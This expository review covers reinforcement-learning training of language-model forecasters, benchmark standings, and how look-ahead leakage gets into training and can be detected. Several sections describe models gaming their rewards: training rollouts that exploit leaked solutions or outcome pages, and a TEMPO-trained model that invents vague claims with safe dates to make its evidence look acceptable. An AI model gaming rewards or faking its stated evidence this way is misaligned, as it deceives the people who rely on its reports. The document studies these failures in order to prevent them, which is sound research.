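Averaging several forecasts from one model is another alternative that takes less compute than training, and it cancels some of the random variation between answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B. This improved the Metaculus score from 0.247 to 0.239, about an eighth of the improvement from training, but made the score on generated questions slightly worse. Calibration got worse on both sets of questions. If a model is consistently overconfident, the median of its forecasts will be overconfident too.

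The headline result of the 2025 reinforcement-learning study includes an ensemble, so the improvement from 0.215 to 0.190 slightly overstates the effect of training alone. A model trained on the large data set with a different algorithm, GRPO without the division, scored 0.192, and the paper does not list it as an ensemble. That model's lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

Combining different models is more useful because they make different mistakes. The best mix of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without the fine-tuned model, the best possible mix scored noticeably worse, and only removing Grok 4 hurt the score more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could be replaced with almost no effect on the score. Outcome training had therefore produced a model that was about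 as accurate as the frontier models but did not simply repeat their forecasts. Mantic appears to have chosen the mix using the test questions, so the exact weights are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Transfer to other questions and tasks

The improvements carry over to questions from other sources. Qwen3-32B trained only on machine-written questions but improved more on human-written questions from Metaculus than on machine-written ones. Turtel and colleagues suggest this is because Metaculus questions cover more prominent events, which get more news coverage. The larger gain may also be because the untrained model was worse calibrated on Metaculus and so had more to correct.

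Transfer between question formats is much weaker. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open questions, or 10,000 of each. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the Brier reward on open questions from −0.009 to just 0.004, while training on open questions raised it to 0.086. Training on open questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on the mix worked reasonably well for both formats.

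The improvement in calibration extended to benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Without any news excerpts, OpenForecaster's confidence matched its accuracy better than the original model's did on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. Chandak and colleagues note that these confidence levels could be used to replace any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

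They also tested whether the model's long-range forecasts were logically consistent. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, for example, has made an error that a trader could exploit. They report a 44% improvement on such checks in the main text, but the detailed results in the appendix add up to only 15%, and to 4% on a second measure. Consistency improved most on questions that join two events with "and". It got worse on the simplest check, which compares an event with its negation, where violations rose by 46%.

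How much a model improves also depends on its earlier training. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not gone through reinforcement learning, gained about 25 percentage points of accuracy on Chandak and colleagues' test, far more than Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained that way. Part of Llama's gain may come from general practice in reasoning and in using the supplied articles, as with the base models that improved at mathematics by playing games.

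### Where forecasting stands in late 2026

The trained models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, and forecasting systems have improved greatly since. Metaculus runs regular tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. A question's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

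where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for six tournaments.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave the true outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't establish that the two teams are equally good. In spring, when they shared 99 questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be modestly better.

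The best people still outperform the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. A typical bot is much weaker than the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown unusual accuracy over many questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above that median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions are arguably harder for AI because they often concern one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from statistical series, where a program can look up base rates.

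The human forecasts in this comparison are old, though. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the fall. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that these would become outdated too. The company had not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it said the sample was small. It also cited professional forecasters' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads date from 2025 and earlier. FutureEval is better evidence because it gives people and bots the same questions at nearly the same time, and its results support near-parity on questions that resolve within a few months.

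### What the leading systems owe to outcome training

Most of the leading systems are general models with research tools. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers about their systems for the spring tournament, the ten best-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches in parallel, reads the web pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated forecasts from commercial models. Cassi's system is similar. It breaks each question into smaller ones, retrieves and filters recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

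The research software around the model has become more important. In Q2 2025, a Metaculus bot that used o3 with one search step and a standard prompt came second of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Metaculus likewise concluded from an earlier survey of bot makers in the Fall 2025 tournament that differences in this software matter more once everyone uses a frontier model. Neither survey can properly separate the effect of the software from that of the model, because the makers of good bots tend to choose both strong models and good tools.

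de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, gives an example of what such research involves. To answer one tournament question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the PDFs of Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. Meanwhile, ordinary chatbots are catching up with specialised systems. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put them only about six months behind.

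Outcome training played no known part in most of this progress. Mantic beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast in the fall of 2025 with models it had not fine-tuned, and wrote in March 2026 that, as far as it knew, the other top tournament systems didn't use fine-tuned models either. In its later experiment, fine-tuning gained about 5 points in FutureEval's units. By rough comparison, the bot team's deficit on yes-or-no questions shrank by about 12 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, mostly with newer general models and better research programs. The two figures come from different questions, and Mantic's model started well below the best general models. Fine-tuning brought it only marginally past them.

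Some newer systems are exceptions. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, told the institute that it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. Lightning Rod Labs (2026), the company behind Turtel and colleagues' studies, announced that its Foresight-v3 had reached fourth place on ForecastBench with an index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. Foresight-v3 runs on a single GPU. The company did not say in the announcement how it trained the model, but its published research uses outcomes for training, and fourth place for such a small model is the best sign so far that this training can substitute for size. Training on outcomes may also have helped the general models, if their developers included resolved forecasting questions, but tournament results cannot show whether they did.

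So far, most outcome training has also left out search, the step on which leading systems compete. Han and colleagues point out that Turtel and colleagues' model received fixed news headlines and that Mantic finished its research before training began. Neither model could learn from outcomes which searches to run or when to stop. FutureWorld and AlphaBet include search in the training loop, and Mantic lists this among its next steps.

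## How does knowledge of the future get into the training signal?

Most outcome training uses past events, because waiting for new ones is slow. By the time the model trains, the answers are already in news archives and databases, and perhaps in the model's own weights. Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the decision time reaches the model or its training signal. Each question sets its own decision time. If a question asks for a forecast as of 1 September 2024, the model may use only information that was available on that day, even if the training takes place in 2026.

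### Why a leak does more harm in training than in testing

If an event has a 70% chance given everything known at the decision time, the best honest forecast, 0.7, earns an average Brier reward of −0.21. If the model finds a page that reports the result in two of eight rollouts, it forecasts 0 or 1 accordingly in those two and earns the maximum reward, 0.

In a test, the leak raises the average reward from −0.21 to about −0.16, so the model looks better than it is. But the leak does not change the model, and a researcher who finds the leak can delete the affected answers and recalculate the score.

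GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average of all eight. Without division by the standard deviation, the two rollouts that found the page get an average advantage of +0.16, and the six that used only permitted information get −0.05. Those six fall below the average whether or not the event happens, although nobody could have made a better forecast from that information. The update makes the searches that led to the page more probable and careful reasoning from incomplete evidence less probable. In live use, no such page exists and the model needs that reasoning.

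Programming tasks show how strongly a reward can favour rollouts that use leaked solutions. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models in training found copies of the code they were supposed to write, for example in software caches. In one early run, rollouts that exploited such copies made up 12.33% of all rollouts on one group of tasks, but 42.84% of those that earned a reward. They were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as the others.

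### Memory in the model's weights

A language model may remember the outcome it is asked to predict. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore what it knew about later events did not help. In another experiment, models recalled exact index levels and economic figures from before their training cutoff, and worked out company names and dates that the researchers had masked.

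Training only on events after the cutoff avoids this if the cutoff is correct. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned for November. Stated cutoffs can also be too late. An audit in Ren and colleagues' survey found that the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the stated date.

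Some developers, including Qwen3's, don't state a training cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, its answers varied, but were most often October 2023 or June 2024. They trained it on events from January 2024 to April 2025, the month of its release, so its original training data may have included some of the earlier outcomes. Their test questions all resolved after the release, so that data could not have included the test answers.

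Training on outcomes can also give a model knowledge of the future. If a model trains on who won an election before it trains on predicting who will win the winning party's earlier primary, it can infer the second answer from the first. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that the model has then always been trained on events just before the one it has to predict, so it learns only short-range forecasting. The order may matter little in practice, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

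### Search results and pages edited later

Search engines' date filters are bad at keeping out information from after the cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they searched for pages from before the question opened and collected roughly 100. They then used a language model to check each page for later information. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

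One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017 but now included launches from 2023. It also returned a harmless 2016 article with a sidebar of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page would not catch every case, because one page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

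A page can reveal an outcome even by leaving something out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so the model could infer the answer.

The team then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Each question had at least one page that revealed its answer.

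| Pages in the prompt | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 0.108 |

These are the worst cases, and the model in the last row saw only leaking pages, so ordinary search would inflate the score less. The comparison between the first two rows matters just as much for training. Pages without leaks improved the forecasts by 0.002, and leaking pages improved them by 0.136. If a developer had trained this model to search with such a filter, nearly all the reward for searching would have come from finding leaks.

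*ForecastGym* (2026) found similar weaknesses in three search services made for AI agents. Tavily gives no dates for its results, so nobody can check its date filter. Exa's filter let through undated results, which made up 61% of the results it returned, and 12% of Serper's results were dated after the cutoff date. With filtered results from Tavily and Exa, a Gemini model had Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.080, better than even the market's forecasts, which were based on evidence collected before the outcome.

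Stricter filters let through much less information from after the cutoff. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results that passed the filter still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such results were spread at random, an agent that read 30 results per question would see at least one on about a third of questions, though the fact would not always bear on the answer.

Later knowledge can also affect how a search engine ranks old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, the year before the attack on the US Capitol. The top results included an article on how the Electoral College works, an odd match for that date before 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. A model can learn from such rankings what later became important, even if every word on the pages is old.

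In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) call future information in the rollout the central threat to the validity of training a model to search for information about past events. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions with several layers of filtering. During training, attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. This drop may suggest that the model wasn't learning to look for leaks, although a model that found them quickly would also search less.

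### Questions that give away the answer

A question can contain its own answer, especially if a language model wrote the question from an article about the outcome. Suppose the question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine, and the prompt includes the background that parliament is about to vote on Yulia Svyrydenko's appointment. A model can answer correctly by copying the only name in the prompt.

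Chandak and colleagues found that questions often revealed their own answers when they built their OpenForesight data set. One model wrote up to three questions from each news article, with background and rules for settling the answer. A second model removed invalid questions and chose the best one from each article. Although the first model was told not to reveal the answer, over 40% of the chosen questions contained it word for word. The second model then rewrote or rejected these questions, which removed about 90% of the leaks, and a program deleted any remaining questions that contained the exact answer.

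To measure the effect, the team trained Qwen3-8B with the same settings on three sets of questions:

| Training questions | Result |
|---|---|
| 30,000 without any filtering | The model became worse at forecasting |
| 30,000 after leak removal only | The model improved |
| 10,000 after all filtering steps | The model improved more, with a third of the data and training |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that leaks harm training and don't just inflate scores. The two sets were the same size, but the leaking set made the model worse while the other made it better. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the model learned shortcuts from the leaking questions. That would explain the result, since copying names from the prompt doesn't help on validation questions without leaks, but they did not examine the model's reasoning to confirm it.

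The difference between the second and third rows can't be attributed to leak removal alone. The full procedure also removed ambiguous questions and those with numerical answers, and all 10,000 questions came from Forbes.

A wrong resolution date can also leak the answer. News outlets report some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, late, so a question's recorded resolution date may be weeks after its answer became public. Chandak and colleagues gave the model only articles published at least a month before the recorded date, but even those could describe the result of such an event. They used another model with web search to correct the dates in the test set, but left the much larger training set uncorrected because fixing it would have cost too much.

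### When is late information a leak?

Levy trained models to match Polymarket prices with the help of news summaries, and in October 2026 published an audit of the 1,024 summaries, two for each of 512 markets. One contained the exact market price at the time of the forecast, seven contained figures close to it, and ten others contained outdated prices that were substantially different. Levy counts the first eight, or 0.8%, as genuine leaks, because the price was the label that the model had to predict. When Afifi and colleagues gave their models the market price, the forecasts of all the models, trained or not, moved close to the market's.

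Four of the eight leaks were in the short summaries that Levy used for the main results. The reward could not fall below −5, so Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models' average scores by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. The trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3. Levy used the last 128 questions for validation, and if all four leaks were among them, the maximum change for that set would be 0.16, which is still less than the lead. Claude was also given the same summaries.

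Some readers also objected to the summary about the ceasefire between Israel and Iran, which wrongly implied that the market had resolved to "yes". The market's deadline was 11 July 2025, and the summary was from 6 October. Levy replies that this is not leakage, because the forecast and the market price were also from October. The model received only information that was available to traders at the time of the forecast.

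That argument is right, since leakage depends on when the model makes its decision, not on the deadline in the question. A late summary would be a leak if the model had to forecast as of June. But a question whose deadline has already passed is poor forecasting practice, because it trains the model to work out from news reports what has already happened rather than to judge what will happen next.

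### Questions that have already resolved

A data set can reveal outcomes even if no single question contains a clue. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and who already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no.

The fact that a question has resolved can also reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that sees the question in a 2025 test and knows that it has resolved can infer that she died before then. The team found that at least 3.8% of questions in one earlier data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

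A model trained only on the questions resolved so far will learn to predict "yes" too often for events with distant deadlines. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various events will happen within five years, and each event has a 10% chance of happening in any year. About 41 will happen by the deadline. After one year, about 10 have happened, and the other 90 questions are still open. A developer who collects only the resolved questions gets 10 examples, all with the answer "yes".

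Questions written from old news have a related bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the level of detail alone suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on the yes-or-no questions in the data set that included this one.

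### Revised figures and missing companies

Economic and financial records change after publication. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, restated its earnings for 1998–2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A model that trains on the corrected figures can learn to sell Enron shares in 2000 because of weak earnings, although investors at the time saw strong ones. Point-in-time data, which keep the figures as they stood on each date, avoid this error.

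A list of companies also contains knowledge of the future if it leaves out those that later failed. This is survivorship bias, as in Wang's benchmark of today's largest companies. Suppose the shares of 100 companies have halved. Thirty of the companies then fail and their shares become worthless, while the shares of the other 70 rise by 30%. Buying all 100 equally would lose 9%. If the data set leaves out the failures, buying every company in it gains 30%, so the reward trains the model to buy shares that have halved.

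Questions generated from news can have the same gap. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a system that generates questions from later news is unlikely to include one about the company's revenue that autumn, which would be zero. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and a model that never trains on such cases will underestimate the risk of failure.

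Researchers rarely discuss this problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee et al., 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and only 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias.

### Profit Mirage

The most direct attempt to measure leakage in trading agents is by Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*. They ran four tests.

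The first compared returns before and after the training cutoff. Five published trading agents, all based on GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023, traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and again in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second. The agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. (The introduction says that the returns fell to a statistical zero, but these figures leave the agents with 38% to 49% of their original Sharpe ratios.)

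The second test changed the information the agents received about ten large companies between January 2022 and June 2023. The team removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of memory, but an agent that always recommends buying would also give the same answers without remembering anything. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would have helped distinguish memory from a fixed tendency.

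The third test consisted of 2,000 questions about the same period, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on 15 March 2022. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 averaged 85% on prices and 90% on price trends. An answer had to be within 1% of the true price to get full marks, so general knowledge of the market would not be enough. This is strong evidence that the models remember market history, but it doesn't show that they use those memories when they trade.

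The fourth test is closest to outcome training. The team fine-tuned two small models on market data for 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was in the training data. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on that period from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%. On dates outside the training data, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% of its starting value.

The tests show that these models know a lot about past markets and that a backtest on a period before the cutoff cannot establish trading skill. They don't show how much of the fall in returns came from memory. Although market returns were equal in 2021 and 2024, different companies and investment styles may have done well in each year. Wang traced most of the return in a typical run to exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. If those styles had higher returns in 2021, the same strategy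 would have earned less in 2024 even without leakage.

### Why a fall after the cutoff is ambiguous

The same doubt applies to forecasts of world events. A model's training data contains more about the months just before its cutoff than about what came later, so its forecasts should get worse as time passes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized the outcomes. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the forecasts of human crowds. A researcher who compared scores before and after a date would have mistaken this difference for leakage.

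Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of real leakage by training two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that articles about past questions stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. One article per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 articles per question improved it by 0.063. Leakage helped most on the hardest questions. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

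Even a vague memory of an outcome can have a large effect on a forecast's squared error. Suppose an event happens, and a forecast made without any memory of it would have been 60%, for a squared error of 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so moving it 30% of the way removes 51%.

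### Cases where leakage proved small

Most of the apparent leakage disappeared when Zhang and Stadie compared leading models with others that had different cutoffs. They found no significant leakage in five models that had seemed to do better on older questions. GPT-5.5 was an exception in one comparison, with a jump of 0.078 Brier points at its December 2025 cutoff, though only 60 questions came from before that date. A comparison with other companies' models gave a nonsignificant jump of 0.034. These tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or larger. Outcome training improved Brier scores by 0.015 to 0.068 in the experiments described earlier, so an undetected leak could be as large as a typical training gain.

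In finance, the effect of look-ahead, or knowledge of the future, depends on the task. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models, one for each year, trained only on text that existed by then. Trading on its predictions gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without that restriction. At least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' Sharpe ratios therefore did not depend on look-ahead. A study of ChronoBERT, a similar series, found that look-ahead had only a modest effect on predictions of the next day's returns from news. In one study, trading on GPT-3.5's readings of headlines even gave better returns when the company names were removed, because the model's knowledge of the companies interfered with its readings more than look-ahead improved them.

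Zhou and colleagues tested their trading system, TradingMoE, for leakage by running it on cryptocurrencies in 2025 with two language models. It returned 68% with Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in September 2024, before the test period, and 74% with the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The second model is also larger and more advanced, so the difference in returns doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. The system had trained on stock data from 2021 to 2023, which both models could have memorized, but memory of 2025 prices cannot explain the 68% return.

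## How can look-ahead leakage be detected and prevented?

A builder can test for leaks in data files by changing the data that was not yet available at the time of a decision and checking whether the decision changes. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) defines this idea exactly. A system is free of look-ahead if, at every decision time, it makes the same decision for any two histories that agree on everything available by then, however they differ afterwards.

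The definition comes from computer security, where a program protects a secret if changing the secret never changes what outsiders see. Here, the future takes the place of the secret. A figure belongs to the future if it became available after the decision, even if it describes an earlier period. For example, if a company publishes its March earnings in May, they count as future data for any decision made in April.

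### Replaying a decision with a different future

One test that follows directly from the definition is to run the system up to a decision, replace all later data with other values, run it again and compare the two decisions.

Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday, 102 on Tuesday and 107 on Wednesday. A rule buys on Tuesday evening if the price is below its three-day average. The program mistakenly centres the average on Tuesday, so it includes Wednesday's price.

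| Wednesday's price | Average | Decision on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 107 (real) | 103 | buy |
| 92 (altered) | 98 | do not buy |
| 110 (altered) | 104 | buy |

A replay with a price of 92 exposes the mistake, but one with 110 does not, because the average changes without changing the decision. It is therefore safer to try several futures and to compare all of the model's inputs as well as its decisions.

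Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Wang's trading benchmark reuses the model's recorded replies when it tests for leakage. The program replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, feeds in the recorded replies without calling the model again, and checks that everything shown to the model up to that day is unchanged, byte for byte. In outcome training, the same test applies to prompts, search results and tools, but not to the reward, which has to depend on the future.

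To find out whether the check works, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs:

- headlines matched to prices by calendar date, so that evening news appears before the afternoon close
- the next day's return in the prompt
- headline times read four hours early
- some headlines dated three days early

Matching headlines to prices by calendar date instead of publication time is an easy mistake, and it can create a large false profit. On Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule that traded on earnings headlines seemed to gain 0.32% per trade when it used calendar dates and closing prices. It lost 0.07% per trade when it used publication times and traded at the next opening price.

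The check originally altered future data from three fixed points in each period and caught 36 of the 48 planted leaks. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in 2026 none of the three points fell on one of those days, so the check missed leaks that lasted a day or less. When Wang moved the points to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks with no false alarms.

### What a replay misses

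If the model memorized in its original training that the share jumped to 107 on Wednesday, it may buy on Tuesday regardless of the prices in the files. Changing the files doesn't change the model's weights, so the system passes the test despite the leak.

A replay also relies on timestamps. If someone has updated an old web page without changing its date, the program will treat the whole page as old and leave it unaltered. And a replay covers only the steps it repeats. All 109 runs that Wang checked with the corrected method passed, despite the survivorship bias in the benchmark's list of stocks, because the list was already in the files and nothing in the replay could change it. To catch this bias, the program must also rebuild the list of stocks or questions under each altered future.

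Even within these limits, a finite number of replays can't prove that a system has no leak. Fonseca proposes checking the program without running it. The check tracks the latest time at which any of a value's inputs became available, does this for every value, and rejects a decision if that time is too late. In the example, the average inherits Wednesday's date from Wednesday's price, and relabeling the average "Tuesday" does not remove that date.

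Fonseca tested this checker on 53 small programs, 33 of them with leaks. The checker found all 33, while a replay test missed 18. But the checker also rejected 15 of the 20 clean programs, including ones that subtract a future value from itself and so cannot be affected by it. Fonseca designed the programs to defeat one method or the other, so these rates are weak evidence of how either method would perform on ordinary code.

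The guarantee holds only if builders express their system in Fonseca's small formal language, the timestamps are right, and the time at which data become available does not depend on the data's values. Fonseca proves that without the last condition, no program can give the right verdict in every case.

### Frozen archives with a safety gap

The simplest way to keep later information out of the prompt is to save the news and prices once and never query the live web. Wang's benchmark stores each period as fixed files and records a digital fingerprint of them with every run, so any later change is detectable. When a timestamp is unclear, the benchmark shows the news late rather than risk showing it early. For example, it treats an item with a date but no time as published at the end of that day.

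A safety gap, such as the month Chandak and colleagues left before each resolution date, adds protection by also excluding the most recent news. It guards against dating errors shorter than the gap, so a one-week gap would have blocked all three of Wang's planted news leaks. However, the model never learns to use the latest news, which may be the most useful. A replay can test whether the archive and the gap work as intended, but someone still has to read a sample of the articles to find new text with old dates.

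### Models that stop at a date, and hidden names

An archive does not stop a model from using what it memorized in training, so *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) concludes that investment systems built from language-model agents "cannot be completely backtested."

The most thorough remedy is a point-in-time model, trained only on text that existed before a given date. Later training stages need the same cutoff, since instructions written in 2025 can contain knowledge from 2025. Builders can test such a model by asking it about later events. The main drawback is that every date needs its own model. With one model per year, as in the ChronoGPT series, a decision made in December has to use a model whose knowledge ends almost a year earlier. Each model also learns from less text than a current one.

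Masking takes much less compute because it keeps the same model and hides the names and dates that might trigger its memory. In Wang's masked runs, companies become codes such as S01, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. The runs also mask well-known people and products in the headlines.

One way to detect leakage is to run the same model with real names and with the names masked. In Wang's 43 pairs of such runs, returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average with real names, but the agents also took more market risk in 38 of the pairs and did not pick stocks noticeably better. A small difference can mean either that memory hardly matters or that the model recognises the companies despite the masking, so it also helps to ask the model to identify what is masked. Masking also keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as what a company sells. It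 is impractical for many world events, because a question about who will become prime minister makes little sense without the country.

### Subtracting remembered outcomes

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the influence of memory while the model writes its answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other contains no data and asks the model to recall what happened to that company after that date. For each possible next token, the method combines the two raw scores:

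adjusted score = (1 + α) × (score with data) − α × (score from memory).

Suppose that, given the data, the model scores "buy" 1 point above "sell", which makes the probability of "buy" 73% if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "buy" 3 points above "sell". With α = 0.5, the adjusted lead is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the probability of "buy" falls to 50%.

The subtraction is useful only if the second prompt brings out the memory, so an automatic search tries different wordings on up to 200 past price movements and keeps the one that gets the most directions right. The method must also avoid subtracting a general belief, such as "Nvidia is a strong company". It therefore sets α according to how confident the model is about a particular company and date, with α at zero if the model is no more confident than usual about that company.

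Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five large US companies. The largest average correction to a model's backtested return for 2010–2020 was −67.1%. A method that damaged the model could also lower returns, so the results for 2025, after the models' cutoffs, are an important control. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio in 2025 stayed within 0.10 of its original value. In a separate test, the rank correlation between eleven models' results before and after the cutoff rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a modest improvement for so few models.

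The method needs no retraining, but it requires a second pass through the model for every token and access to the raw scores, which most commercial models do not provide. These experiments cover only backtests, not training a model on rewards from the adjusted decisions.

### Does TEMPO remove the knowledge or only its visible use?

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains a model not to use information from after the decision time. The model must list dated evidence, write an explanation that cites the list, and make a prediction. A second language model checks whether the stated dates are plausible, and a program counts the claims from after that time.

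The model writes 12 answers to each question, and GRPO compares them. If any of the 12 contains a late claim, the reward for the whole group depends mainly on the number n of late claims in each answer:

reward = e^(−0.5n).

An answer with no late claims gets 1, and an answer with one gets about 0.61. The reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions only when none of the 12 answers in a group has a late claim. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing one, 28% of groups meet this condition, so the model has to stop citing late evidence before it can gain much from accuracy.

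The experiments used two Qwen models and three tasks: ranking five stocks by their return over the next six months, predicting athletes' salaries, and predicting court rulings. The table compares TEMPO with the untrained models, which received only an instruction to ignore later information. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and a random ranking of stocks scores 0.5 on average.

| Task and model | Late claims, untrained | Late claims, TEMPO | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, TEMPO | Untrained, events after cutoff |
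|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Qwen3 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Stocks, Qwen3.5 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 0.690 | 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries, Qwen3 | 8.1% | 3.7% | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 11.9% | 1.7% | 0.558 | 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Rulings, Qwen3 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Rulings, Qwen3.5 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.647 |

TEMPO clearly reduces late claims, but it doesn't remove the knowledge behind them from the model. Zhang and Stadie say the model doesn't need to forget anything and only has to learn which facts to use. The results don't settle whether it stops using the rest.

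The program counts late claims only in the evidence list, so the reward does not penalise late information in the reasoning that the model writes before the list. Once a group is clean, the reward favours accurate predictions of outcomes that the model may remember. An answer that recalls the result without saying so and cites only old evidence would therefore get a very high reward. Under an early version of the reward, the model began to invent vague claims with safe dates, which shows that it can learn to make its evidence look acceptable. The final version rewards longer and better-cited lists, but still does not check whether the claims are true.

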